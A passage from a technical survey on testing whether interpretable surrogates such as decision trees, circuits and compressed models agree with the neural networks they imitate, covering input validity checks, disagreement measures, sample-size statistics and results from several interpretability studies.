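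Other false alarms arose because the program did not recognise that two differently worded answers meant the same thing. This problem remains when comparing a network with its surrogate. In a third group, the answers differed in meaning but were both correct, such as "son" and "successor" for the relation between Charles II and Charles I. If the network outputs "son" and the surrogate outputs "successor", the surrogate has still behaved differently from the network.

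Repeating a failed test shows whether the failure is due to randomness in the model's output, but someone still has to check the changed text for bad edits. Cho and colleagues repeated the failed tests until each had run ten times. Of the false alarms that came from bad edits, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real faults.

### How well validity checks work

Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one that a person can confidently give a label from the task. Validity in this sense is easy to measure, but it is not the same as plausibility. Fog can hide a road so completely that nobody can tell which way it bends, yet a driving network must still output a steering angle. An image of that road belongs in a fidelity test if such fog occurs where the car will drive. Conversely, anyone can label a cartoon dog, but a street camera will rarely record one.

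Human raters can judge both realism and class preservation if asked about each separately. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) has people rate whether an image keeps its original class and how realistic it looks, and it counts the images they are unsure about. The realism rating is essential for a fidelity test, while the class question is only needed to identify inputs whose correct answer hasn't changed.

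People often disagree, though, about whether an image is valid. Riccio and Tonella showed each image to two people and discarded it if they disagreed. This removed between 24% and 32% of the house-number images, depending on the program that generated them. The remaining images are the clear cases, so error rates based on them probably understate how often automatic checks are wrong.

In the power-equipment study, two trained labellers first removed distorted and unnatural images, and the company's experts then checked the rest. Only 54.2% of the images passed. But the experts also rejected images in which the added weather had hidden a defect, such as a cracked insulator, or made one seem to appear. A fidelity test could keep many of these images, because equipment can look equally realistic with or without a crack.

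Automatic validators are meant to replace this work with a density model, which estimates how typical an input is of the training data. Riccio and Tonella tested two, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. After training on ordinary images, it rebuilds similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the validator rejects any image whose rebuilding error is above a set limit. DAIV sets this limit by comparing ordinary images with images from a different domain, such as clothes when the task is digits. SelfOracle uses only ordinary images and sets the limit so that it would reject very few of them.

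Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, which they call a good match. Adding up their counts across all programs and tasks gives a less favourable result.

| Validator | Valid images it rejected | Invalid images it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 216 of 819 (26%) | 55 of 95 (58%) |
| SelfOracle | 107 of 819 (13%) | 66 of 95 (69%) |

Both validators accepted most of the images they should have removed. Because people considered 819 of the 914 images valid, a program that accepted everything would have agreed with them 90% of the time. Results were worst for DeepXplore's digits. DAIV accepted all 18 invalid ones and rejected 65 of the 75 valid ones, probably because DeepXplore often turns the black background grey. People ignore this change, but a grey background is unlike the images the autoencoder was trained on.

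A validator trained on ordinary data tends to reject unusual but realistic inputs. This is a serious weakness in a fidelity test, because a surrogate is most likely to fail on those inputs.

Combining several measures with some human labelling works better. Ghobari and colleagues calculate 13 measures of the difference between an original image and its altered version, including VIF and an autoencoder's error. A simple classifier uses them to predict whether the altered image is valid. If the classifier's confidence is too low, a person labels the image and the program retrains the classifier with that label.

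| Images | Share labelled by people | Overall accuracy | Errors among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | 19.5% | 96% | 5.0% |
| Power equipment | 43.0% | 99% | 1.8% |
| Small photographs | 48.8% | 96% | 7.8% |
| Small photographs | 82.1% | 99% | 5.6% |

The overall accuracy in the last column is calculated from the other two columns. It includes the images that people labelled, which the study counts as correct. The 99% accuracy on small photographs therefore depends on people labelling four fifths of the images, and the program got about one in 18 of the others wrong. The method is still more accurate than either VIF or an autoencoder's error alone, given the same amount of human work.

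Testers can also generate fewer invalid images in the first place. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), the share of generated digits that people accepted rose from 44% to 80% when the generator stayed closer to its most typical outputs. The 44% comes from only 25 images. Staying closer to typical outputs also makes the images less varied.

Arif and colleagues tried a measure called kernel inception distance, which compares a set of altered images with ordinary ones using the internal outputs of a trained network. Altered driving scenes generally looked valid at distances up to about 0.06. For small photographs, two alterations could have the same distance even though only one left the images recognisable. Testers therefore have to look at examples near the limit before relying on such a measure.

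Testers often check paraphrases with an entailment model, which predicts whether one sentence must be true if another is. If each sentence entails the other, they mean the same. Testers can also ask a general language model whether the meaning has changed. Cho and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the errors to expect. One of their four tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and on the unmodified sentences the models' answers differed from the human labels in about 29% of tests. The error rate for paraphrase checks may be lower, because they need only two possible answers and this task had three. Current models are probably better too. A model that checks its own paraphrases may repeat its own errors, so a different model should check them.

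In a fidelity test, an entailment check should mark which inputs preserve the answer, not decide which inputs to keep. As a filter, it would reject every negation and most changes of name, even though these are perfectly good sentences. To check validity, a rater or language model should judge whether a user of the system might plausibly have written the sentence. A density model for text has the same fault as the image validators, because it rejects improbable sentences, including those with real typing errors.

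### Choosing the seeds

A transformation can only vary what the seed already contains. Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that seed-based methods of differential testing depend heavily on the quality of the seeds. For example, rotating and blurring daytime photographs will not show how a surrogate behaves at night, so the tester needs some night photographs or a generator that can make them.

The safest default is to draw seeds at random from the inputs the network receives in use and add more for rare classes. Riccio and Tonella used only the digit 5 for their number tasks and only pizza for photographs, to save computing time. This would be too narrow for a fidelity test, because the same change can affect classes differently. For example, an 8 keeps its label when turned upside down, but a 6 becomes a 9.

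Testers should keep seeds that the network gets wrong, because a faithful surrogate must keep reproducing the network's existing errors when the input changes. Programs that look for a network's errors generally start from inputs it classifies correctly, since an input it already gets wrong can't reveal a new error. Existing errors are often stable. In 27% of Cho and colleagues' tests, the model's original answer was wrong but its outputs still satisfied the relation.

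The tester should set aside the seeds before making any altered copies. If the surrogate learned from an upright 7 and the test contains the same 7 tilted by 5 degrees, the result will look better than it should. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so each recording should go entirely to training or entirely to testing.

### Keeping some kinds of change for the test

Someone who trains a decision tree to imitate a network may add rotated digits to the training data so that the tree copies the network's behaviour on them. High agreement on other rotated digits then shows that the training worked, but is little evidence that the two will agree on blurred or dirty images. DeepTest's retraining on images with fog and rain had the same limitation.

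A better test uses a family of transformations that was not used to make the surrogate. A family is a group of changes with similar effects. Rotation, shifting and shearing all move pixels, so a surrogate trained on two of them is partly prepared for the third. Brightness and contrast form another family, and blur and noise might form a third. Hu and colleagues' hazard checklist offers a way to group changes by their cause. For text, misspellings, rewordings and changes of meaning are natural families. If a language model wrote paraphrases for the training data, those in the test should come from another model or from people, since the surrogate could learn the first model's typical wording.

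Suppose a tree agrees with its network on 97% of rotated and brightened digits, which were in its training data, but on only 80% of blurred ones, which were not. The 80% is the better estimate of agreement under untested transformations, although one family of transformations is weak evidence about the rest. The tester could leave out each family in turn, train a new tree on the others and compare the results. This evaluates the training method, since each round produces a different tree. To evaluate one finished surrogate, the tester has to keep at least one family out of its training data.

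Surrogates that involve no training need the same precaution. Researchers choose which components to include in a circuit, and they may change that choice after seeing how the circuit performs on reworded prompts. The next test then needs a family of transformations that did not influence the choice.

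## Measuring disagreement and deciding how many inputs are enough

After running both models on the transformed inputs, the tester needs a way to measure how far apart their outputs are, and enough inputs to trust the result. There is no standard measure. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations of AI systems, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and noted that the field has no consensus on which to use. Four simple measures cover most comparisons between a network and its surrogate, but each can mislead.

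### Measures for a single input

For a classifier, let f_k(x) and g_k(x) be the probabilities that the network and the surrogate assign to class k. The simplest measure is label disagreement, which is 1 if the two models' most probable classes differ and 0 if they match. The difference in probability is

TV(x) = ½ Σ_k |f_k(x) − g_k(x)|

and runs from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs that have no class in common. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence depends on ratios instead:

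KL(x) = Σ_k f_k(x) ln( f_k(x) / g_k(x) ).

It is 0 for identical outputs and has no upper limit. Here are four invented cases, in which a digit is either a 7 or a 1:

| Network (7, 1) | Surrogate (7, 1) | Same label? | Difference in probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | No | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.55, 0.45 | Yes | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.999999, 0.000001 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.08 |
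| 0.90, 0.10 | 1, 0 | Yes | 0.10 | Infinite |

Label disagreement is a misleading measure when the network is close to a tie. The outputs in the top row are almost identical but count as a disagreement, while those in the next row count as agreement even though the network is nearly certain of the label and the surrogate barely favors it. Near-ties probably cause many of the disagreements between a network and a close copy. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 4-bit quantization reduces a language model's confidence in the right answer mostly on questions where the full model's confidence was already low.

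The tester should therefore record the network's lead, which is the gap between its two highest probabilities. The labels can differ only if the difference in probability is at least half the lead. For example, if the network assigns 0.80 to the digit 7 and 0.15 to the digit 1, its lead is 0.65, so the surrogate can choose a different label only if the difference in probability is at least 0.325.

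Studies of compressed language models often count "flips" instead, which *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) defines as answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right. Counting flips requires knowing the correct answers, and it misses every case in which the two models give different wrong answers. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates flips that improve the answer from those that make it worse. This helps someone choosing a compressed model, but both kinds are failures in a fidelity test.

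The difference in probability can hide large errors about unlikely outcomes. In the third row, the surrogate's probability of a 1 is ten thousand times lower than the network's, but the difference is only 0.01. This error would matter if the unlikely class were a dangerous fault. KL divergence is more sensitive to such errors and is about 100 times larger in this row than in the top one.

But this sensitivity makes KL divergence useless for many surrogates, because it is infinite whenever the surrogate assigns zero probability to a class that the network gives a nonzero probability. A decision tree that outputs only a class always does this. KL divergence also changes if f and g are swapped. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each model's output with the average of the two, and it gives about 0.04 for the bottom row. Munoz and colleagues chose it over KL divergence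 for these reasons when measuring how evenly a model relies on its input features.

A model and its surrogate can give the same answer even when the KL divergence between them is large. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared a language model with a circuit and found one input with a divergence of 5.31 on which both gave the same top answer, and another with a divergence of 0.60 on which the answers differed. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines how many changed answers a given divergence implies, which depends on the measure and the texts. It is best to report label disagreement together with the difference in probability, and to add KL divergence if small probabilities matter and the surrogate never outputs zero.

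For continuous outputs such as steering angles, the usual measure is the squared error, (f(x) − g(x))². Different distributions of errors can have the same average. A surrogate that is 1 degree off on each of 100 pictures has a mean squared error of 1, and so does a surrogate that is 10 degrees off on one picture and exact on the other 99.

Munoz and colleagues use a relative error, which is |f(x) − g(x)| divided by the larger of |f(x)| and |g(x)|. This works badly for steering, where many correct angles are close to zero. If the network outputs 0.1 degrees and the surrogate outputs 0.2, the relative error is 50%, the same as for outputs of 10 and 20 degrees.

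### A tolerance for continuous outputs

Two continuous outputs almost never match exactly, so the tester needs a limit above which a difference counts as a disagreement. DeepTest compares a steering network with human labels and sets the limit at λ times the network's mean squared error on unmodified images. To adapt this rule to surrogates, the tester can replace the human label with the original network's output, and the baseline error with the error between f and g on the seeds. The adapted rule is a construction, not a published result:

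(f(T(x_i)) − g(T(x_i)))² ≤ λ · MSE_fg

where

MSE_fg = (1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − g(x_i))².

Suppose a surrogate is 1 degree away from the network on every seed, so MSE_fg is 1. With λ = 5, the limit on the difference between their outputs is √5, or about 2.2 degrees. If the network outputs 6 degrees for a foggy picture and the surrogate outputs 3, they differ by 3 degrees, so the picture is a disagreement input.

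Choosing λ involves the same trade-off that Tian and colleagues describe for DeepTest, and the rule again allows larger differences for worse models. A surrogate that is 4 degrees off on every seed has a limit of 8.9 degrees, while one that matches the network exactly on the seeds has a limit of zero, so any difference counts as a failure.

A fixed limit, such as 3 degrees for every surrogate, avoids both problems and makes surrogates comparable. The relative rule can still show whether a transformation makes the match worse than it was on the seeds. The tester should then apply the rule to the untransformed seeds too, because some of them will also exceed the limit. If the differences are normally distributed around zero, about 2.5% of seeds exceed it at λ = 5. The surrogate must not have been trained on these seeds, or the baseline will be too low.

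### Does the surrogate change when the network changes?

Comparing outputs can miss a difference in how the models react to a transformation. Suppose that darkening a picture changes the network's steering angle from 2 degrees to 6, surrogate A's from 3 to 7, and surrogate B's from 3 to 5. Both surrogates are off by 1 degree before and after the change, but A's angle changed by 4 degrees, like the network's, and B's by only 2.

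Most inputs keep their class when transformed, so a surrogate can agree with a classifier on most of them without reproducing any of its class changes. Suppose a surrogate matches the network on 1,000 unrotated digits, and rotation changes the network's class for 50 of them but never changes the surrogate's. The surrogate still agrees with the network on 95% of the rotated digits. The tester should therefore report how many of the 50 the surrogate moved to the same new class, and how often it changed class when the network did not.

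There is a precedent for comparing reactions in this way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *ModelDiff*, wanted to detect whether someone had built one network from another, for instance by copying it without permission. Their program pairs each seed image with an adversarial version and measures the distance between a network's outputs on the two. The distances for all the pairs form a list, which they call a decision distance vector. The program then compares the two networks' lists, v and w, by their cosine similarity:

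similarity = Σ v_i w_i / ( √(Σ v_i²) · √(Σ w_i²) ).

In the paper's illustration, network f has the distances 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, network g has 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and network h has 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The formula gives a similarity of 0.998 for f and g, and 0.64 for f and h. The method compares each output only with other outputs from the same network, so it works even if the networks sort images into different classes.

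Li and colleagues tested the program on 144 pairs in which one network came from the other. They counted a result as correct if the pair scored higher than all 71 comparison pairs of unrelated networks. The program was correct for 132 pairs (91.7%). All 12 failures involved "stolen" networks, which had a different design from the original and had learned only from its outputs. Decision trees and linear surrogates also learn from a network's outputs, so they too may react differently from the network near its decision boundary.

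To use the idea in a fidelity test, the tester can replace the adversarial image with T(x). Cosine similarity is a poor choice for the final comparison because it ignores the size of the changes. A surrogate whose output always moves half as far as the network's gets a perfect score of 1. Unrelated lists of distances also score highly because distances are never negative. For example, two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. Plotting the surrogate's changes against the network's, or averaging the differences between them, is more informative. For continuous outputs, the changes should keep their signs so that 4 degrees to the left does not match 4 degrees to the right.

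### Three rates from the same test

The tester also has to combine the results for individual inputs. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 seed photographs and makes a version of each at five brightness levels. The network and surrogate disagree on 20 of the unmodified seeds and on 250 of the 5,000 transformed inputs. For 140 of the seeds, they disagree at one or more of the five levels.

| Inputs | Disagreements | Rate |
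|---|---|---|
| Unmodified seeds | 20 of 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 40% of original brightness | 115 of 1,000 | 11.5% |
| 60% | 60 of 1,000 | 6.0% |
| 80% | 30 of 1,000 | 3.0% |
| 120% | 23 of 1,000 | 2.3% |
| 140% | 22 of 1,000 | 2.2% |
| All transformed inputs | 250 of 5,000 | 5.0% |
| Seeds with any disagreement | 140 of 1,000 | 14.0% |

The average rate of 5% depends on which levels the tester chose. Without the darkest level, it would be 3.4%. To estimate how often the models will disagree in use, the tester needs to weight each level by how common it is. Suppose 90% of real pictures are close to the 80% and 120% levels, 5% to the brightest, 4% to the 60% level and 1% to the darkest. The weighted rate is then about 2.9%.

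The rates at each level are the most useful for understanding the surrogate. Here, the surrogate copies the network well on bright pictures but does worse as they get darker, which the average doesn't show.

The share of seeds with any disagreement, 14%, measures how many photographs the tester can make the models disagree on by changing the brightness. Adding brightness levels can raise this share but never lower it, so two surrogates are comparable only if the tester used the same levels for both. Some of the 140 seeds may be among the 20 on which the models disagreed before the brightness was changed, and the tester should count these separately because the change did not cause the disagreement.

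### Why the 5,000 inputs are not independent

With 1,000 randomly chosen seeds, the 95% margin of error for the 14% is

1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 / 1,000) = 0.022,

or about 2 percentage points either way. The same formula with 5,000 inputs gives a margin of 0.6 points for the average rate of 5%, but this is too small. The five versions of a photograph show the same scene, and if the network was close to a tie on the original, the surrogate may disagree on several of them. The second version of a photograph therefore adds less information than a new photograph would.

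Language-model testers face the same problem when several questions concern one passage. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, gives a formula from survey research for the effect of such groups:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of inputs per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If ρ is 0.4 in the brightness example, the design effect is 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6. The 5,000 inputs are then worth about 1,920 independent ones, and the margin of error is 1 point instead of 0.6. If all five versions of a photograph always gave the same result, ρ would be 1 and the inputs would be worth only 1,000.

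The tester does not have to estimate ρ. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates a clustered standard error, which adds the correlations within each group to the ordinary formula. When every seed has the same number of versions, the tester can get nearly the same result more simply by calculating the disagreement rate for each seed and then the standard error from those 1,000 rates.

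Another option is to draw 1,000 seeds at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculate the rate with all five versions of each. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups this way.

All these methods need a reasonable number of seeds. Ten photographs with 500 versions each make 5,000 inputs but reveal very little about other photographs. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the normal approximation behind the usual margin of error is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, and recommends a Bayesian model for grouped data.

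To estimate only the average disagreement rate, it is most efficient to use each seed once, with a randomly chosen transformation strength. For the same number of runs, 5,000 seed photographs with one version each give a smaller margin of error than 1,000 with five. Estimating the share of seeds with any disagreement still requires several versions of each seed.

### How many inputs to draw

When a test finds no disagreements, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is clearly wrong. A better approach is to work out how high the true rate could be. If the models disagree on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

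p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

It takes about 300 inputs without a disagreement to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. In the brightness test, n would be the number of seeds. If none of the 1,000 seeds had a disagreement at any level, at most 0.3% of such photographs would be affected, not the 0.06% that 5,000 independent inputs would imply.

The same reasoning works when there are some disagreements. The upper limit is the highest disagreement rate at which this few disagreements or fewer would still occur 5% of the time. For the 20 disagreements among 1,000 unmodified seeds, the limit is about 2.9%.

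Comparing two surrogates takes more inputs than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of telling a disagreement rate of 5% from one of 7%, a tester needs about 2,200 independent inputs for each surrogate, according to the standard approximation that *evalci* also uses. Testing both surrogates on the same inputs usually reduces this number. A tester who compares them under many transformations should correct for chance findings, because 20 comparisons at the 5% significance level produce one false difference on average.

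The size of the disagreements can matter as well as their number. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso compared three circuits with their full models and wanted an upper limit on a high percentile of the KL divergence. The 95th percentile, for example, is the value that only 5% of inputs exceed. The 95th percentile of a sample would be too low about half the time, so they use a slightly higher value from the sample. For n independent inputs, percentile p and safety margin ε, this is the value in position (p + ε)n, rounded up, counting from the smallest. The binomial distribution gives the probability that this value is at least as high as the true percentile.

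| Percentile | Safety margin | Confidence | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 4 points | 95% | 59 |
| 95th | 1 point | 95% | 1,282 |
| 95th | 1 point | 99% | 2,437 |
| 99th | 0.5 points | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99.9th | 0.05 points | 99.9% | 31,236 |

With 59 inputs, the limit is the largest value in the sample. The chance that all 59 values fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. With 1,282 inputs, the limit is the 52nd largest value, which is usually much closer to the true percentile. The method works for any measure of disagreement, but it places no limit on disagreement for the remaining 5% of inputs.

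In their main experiment, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 altered ones, making a million pairs. Because the pairs overlapped, they counted only 1,000 independent samples, which reduced the confidence for the 95th percentile, with a 1-point margin, to about 92%.

### Sampled inputs and searched inputs

These limits apply only to the population from which the tester drew the inputs. If the tester picks photographs at random from a company's records and brightness levels at random from a fixed range, the limits hold for other photographs from those records at brightness levels in that range. They do not cover fog or photographs from another country.

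They also do not apply to inputs found by search. A search chooses inputs based on which earlier ones brought the models closer to disagreement, so its inputs are neither independent nor typical. If DFLARE finds disagreements in 4% of its queries, that figure does not estimate how often the models disagree in use. Likewise, finding no disagreement in 1,000 queries on variants of one photograph does not show that the rate is below 0.3%.

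TensorFuzz's test of a 16-bit digit network shows how much the two kinds of result can differ. None of the 10,000 ordinary test images produced a disagreement, which puts the rate on such images below 0.03% at 95% confidence, yet the search found disagreements near most of its starting images. Both results can be true because the search used noisy images, which the ordinary test images do not represent.

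A tester can still draw a statistical conclusion from a search by treating each seed as one trial. If the same search with the same budget finds no disagreement from 1,000 random seeds, the tester can be 95% confident that it would find one from at most 0.3% of similar seeds. A better search might find more. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes fidelity on a finite set of points from exact equivalence on every possible input, which requires formal verification instead of sampling.

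### Bounds on the disagreement between a model and its surrogate

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, instead use disagreement to prove an upper limit on a network's error rate. They train a simpler model as a surrogate, prove a limit on its error rate, and add a limit on how often the two models disagree. They use a surrogate because existing theory gives loose limits for large networks but tight ones for certain simpler models.

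This works because whenever one model is right and the other is wrong, their labels must differ. The gap between their error rates therefore cannot exceed their disagreement rate:

|error(f) − error(g)| ≤ P( f and g give different labels ).

Bazinet and colleagues bound the right-hand side by counting disagreements on a set of unlabelled examples and taking the highest plausible disagreement rate, using the same method that gives 3/n when the count is zero. The examples must be independent draws from the population of interest, and neither model may have learned from them.

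If the tester uses the same inputs to train or choose the surrogate, the upper limit on the disagreement rate has to be looser. For instance, if a tester picks the best of 100 surrogates, the limit for each one can have only a 0.05% chance of being wrong, to keep the total chance within 5%. If the chosen surrogate shows no disagreements on n inputs, the limit is then about 7.6/n instead of 3/n.

The limits in the paper hold with 99% probability. The table shows results for surrogates made of a partly trained network and 30 to 40 bytes of further adjustments.

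| Images | Surrogate's test error | Limit for surrogate | Network's test error | Limit for network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.89% | 2.45% | 0.50% | 3.45% |
| Small photographs | 14.95% | 20.15% | 5.84% | 35.06% |

The disagreement adds only 1 percentage point to the surrogate's own error limit for digits but about 15 points for photographs, where the final limit is six times the network's measured error. The photograph surrogate is much less accurate than the network, so the two must often disagree. Surrogates trained on a random part of the data gave tighter limits, 1.79% for digits and 17.36% for photographs, but they had the same design as the network and were no easier to interpret.

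Bazinet and colleagues chose these surrogates because their error is easy to bound, not because they are interpretable. But the bound on disagreement doesn't depend on either model's design, so it works equally well for a decision tree or a circuit. A tester measuring fidelity can use this bound and ignore the error rates.

The paper's experiment with quantized copies comes closest to this use. Bazinet and colleagues compared two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with 4-bit copies on classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The best 4-bit copies had a disagreement limit of about 2%, meaning that, with 99% probability, each copy labels no more than about 2% of similar reviews differently from its original. Its accuracy therefore differs by no more than about 2 percentage points. To get such a limit for reworded reviews, a tester would have to draw reviews at random, reword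 each one once, and count the disagreements on the reworded versions.

A second version of the bound uses differences in probability instead of differences in labels. It applies to error measures that change only gradually as the probabilities change. For GPT-2, the limit on the network's error was loose, at 0.152, when the measured error was 0.010 and the error on this scale is always below 0.18. This was largely because GPT-2's small surrogate imitated it less closely. The limit was lower, at 0.059, for DistilBERT, whose surrogate was nearly as accurate as the original.

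## What tests on shifted and reworded inputs have found about interpretable surrogates

Five studies come close to a differential test of an interpretable surrogate. They run a simplified transformer, a circuit, a sparse replacement for part of a model, or a linear model on inputs unlike those used to build it, such as more deeply nested brackets, reworded sentences, financial filings or homes in poorer districts. None of them rotates, darkens or blurs images the way DeepXplore and DeepTest do. Surrogates that agreed closely with the original model on familiar inputs often agreed less on the new ones, and the size of the drop depended heavily on the kind of change.

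### Simplified transformers on new brackets and code

Friedman and colleagues designed their bracket experiment to test several kinds of unfamiliar input separately. The sentences contain 20 types of bracket, and each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. They trained a two-layer transformer on 200,000 sentences with brackets nested up to ten levels deep. The model appears to use its first attention layer to work out how deeply nested each position is, and its second to find the latest unmatched bracket at the same depth.

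The surrogates simplify only the second layer. For the compressed surrogate, the researchers kept the few directions that accounted for most of the variation in the queries and keys from 1,000 training sentences. For the clustered one, they used the same sentences to choose the typical values. The third uses one-hot attention, where only the highest-scoring position counts, and doesn't depend on training sentences.

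Each test set contained 20,000 sentences, and the score covered only closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners.

| Test sentences | Original network's accuracy | Match with four dimensions | Match with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structure, different bracket types | Perfect | Nearly 100% | Close |
| New structure, same maximum depth | Nearly perfect | Much lower | Close |
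| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Lower | Lower, because the surrogate is slightly more accurate |

The familiar sentences kept a pattern of opening and closing brackets from the training data but changed the bracket types, as a tester might change the names in a sentence. A tester who tried only this change would have concluded that four dimensions were enough. The familiar sentences were also short, with at most 30 brackets, so the researchers included a separate set of new structures with at most 32 brackets, which makes it unlikely that length alone explains the gap.

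When compressed to eight dimensions, the surrogate often failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original still gave the right answer. The compressed queries and keys recorded the parity of a depth more accurately than the exact depth. When the original made a mistake at a familiar depth, it tended to attend two levels too high or too low, and the surrogate did the same. Beyond depth ten, their errors no longer matched. The surrogate could therefore help explain the original's mistakes at familiar depths but not at new ones.

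One-hot attention failed for a different reason. On deep sentences, the original model sometimes gave the right bracket the highest score but spread so much attention over other positions that it answered incorrectly. One-hot attention removes the cause of this error because it ignores those other positions.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network may use extra directions for depths above ten, which a compression based on shallower sentences would drop. Including deeper sentences when choosing the directions might help, but perhaps not enough, because the compression may still drop a feature that is important for unfamiliar inputs if it accounts for little of the variation.

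They also tested the idea on real code. They trained three networks, each with four layers of four attention heads, to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. Then they compressed the queries and keys of one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Agreement was significantly lower on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions, but it did not visibly drop on Java functions with deeper nesting. In code written by people, the type of bracket tends to go with other clues in the text, so the exact depth may matter less than it does in artificial sentences.

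The biggest losses came when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Compressing one head to 16 of its 64 dimensions cut agreement on such words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. This head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The gap between languages was smaller for spaces and reserved words, which the network can often predict from the characters just before them.

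The code results cover only characters that the original model predicted correctly, so they don't show whether the surrogates reproduce its mistakes. Compressing several heads at once might reduce agreement further.

### Circuits and their replacement inputs

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from their models. Two of the circuits come from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. One handles sentences such as "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", where the next word should be "Tiffany". The other completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third circuit comes from a small four-layer model and handles Python code. It predicts which of a function's parameters the accompanying description should cover next.

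While a circuit ran, signals from a second text, the replacement input x̃, overwrote those in the rest of the model. The circuit's output therefore depends on both texts, so g(x) becomes g(x, x̃). In the main experiment, any replacement input could be paired with any ordinary input. A second experiment used more closely matched pairs, as other researchers had when they first found the circuits. The paired sentences had the same place and object in the name task, and the same event and century in the year task. In the code task, the paired inputs differed only in some parameter names.

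Each experiment used a million pairs per task. The table shows the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's.

| Task | Mean, any pair | Maximum, any pair | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Code | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Years | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Matching the pairs reduces the mean divergence by a factor of about 9 for names, 3 for code and 26 for years. So most of the mean divergence in the main experiment came from the choice of replacement inputs.

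Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the unrestricted pairs by arguing that the published explanation of the name circuit doesn't involve the place or the object, so if the explanation is complete, changing them outside the circuit should make no difference. That is a reasonable test of the explanation, but it is stricter than the circuits' original evaluations. KL divergence also covers every next word, so it penalises the circuit for changes in the probability of "the" or "them" as well as in the choice between two names. Anyone using the circuit to predict the model should put more weight on the matched figures and report how they chose the replacement inputs.

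Even with matched pairs, the circuits sometimes failed badly. For names, half of the divergences were below 0.42 and only 1% were above 2.49, but the largest was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. For code, the largest divergence was about 9 standard deviations above the mean.

Among the sentences about names, six of the ten worst pairs in the main experiment and seven of the ten listed for matched pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, although each of the dataset's eight objects is equally likely to appear. In one matched example, Alicia and Steven are at a hospital and "Steven gave a kiss to" someone. The model's top answer is "Alicia", while the circuit's is "Steven". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active when a sentence mentions something romantic.

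Their data support a link with particular objects better than a link with romance. Four of the worst pairs in the main experiment involve a kiss, but all four use the same sentence about Erica and Justin with different replacement inputs. The other four involve a basketball. A ring is at least as romantic as a necklace, but it appears only once in the two lists. When the researchers grouped all the results by object, divergences were especially high for kisses and necklaces, but they were also high for some other objects and places. A controlled transformation that changes "kiss" to "snack" in the same sentence and keeps the names, place and replacement signals fixed could separate these possibilities.

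The worst results for code had a clearer cause. Seven of the ten worst pairs in the main experiment shared one replacement input, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, information from that input leaked into the output. The circuit's top answer was "file", which did not appear in the function it was supposed to complete.

The year circuit did best, but even when its divergence from the model was small, the two sometimes gave different top answers. In the worst matched example, an event starts in 1520, and the model's top answer for the last two digits of the end year is 30, while the circuit's is 21. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso count this as a good result because both years are possible. In a fidelity test it is a disagreement, because the circuit does not predict the model's answer.

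### Circuits on reworded prompts

The name circuit's test sentences all followed similar templates. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found a circuit using one version of a task, then changed the template and tested the circuit on versions with a different word order, more people or different kinds of names. (This Rai is not the one who compared BERT-large with smaller related models.)

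The study covers four tasks: the name task, addition, continuing a repeated sequence of names, and remembering which item is in which box. The researchers wrote 32 versions of these tasks, with 600 prompts for finding each circuit and 200 for testing it. They used GPT-2 Small and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but left out tasks that a model could not do well enough.

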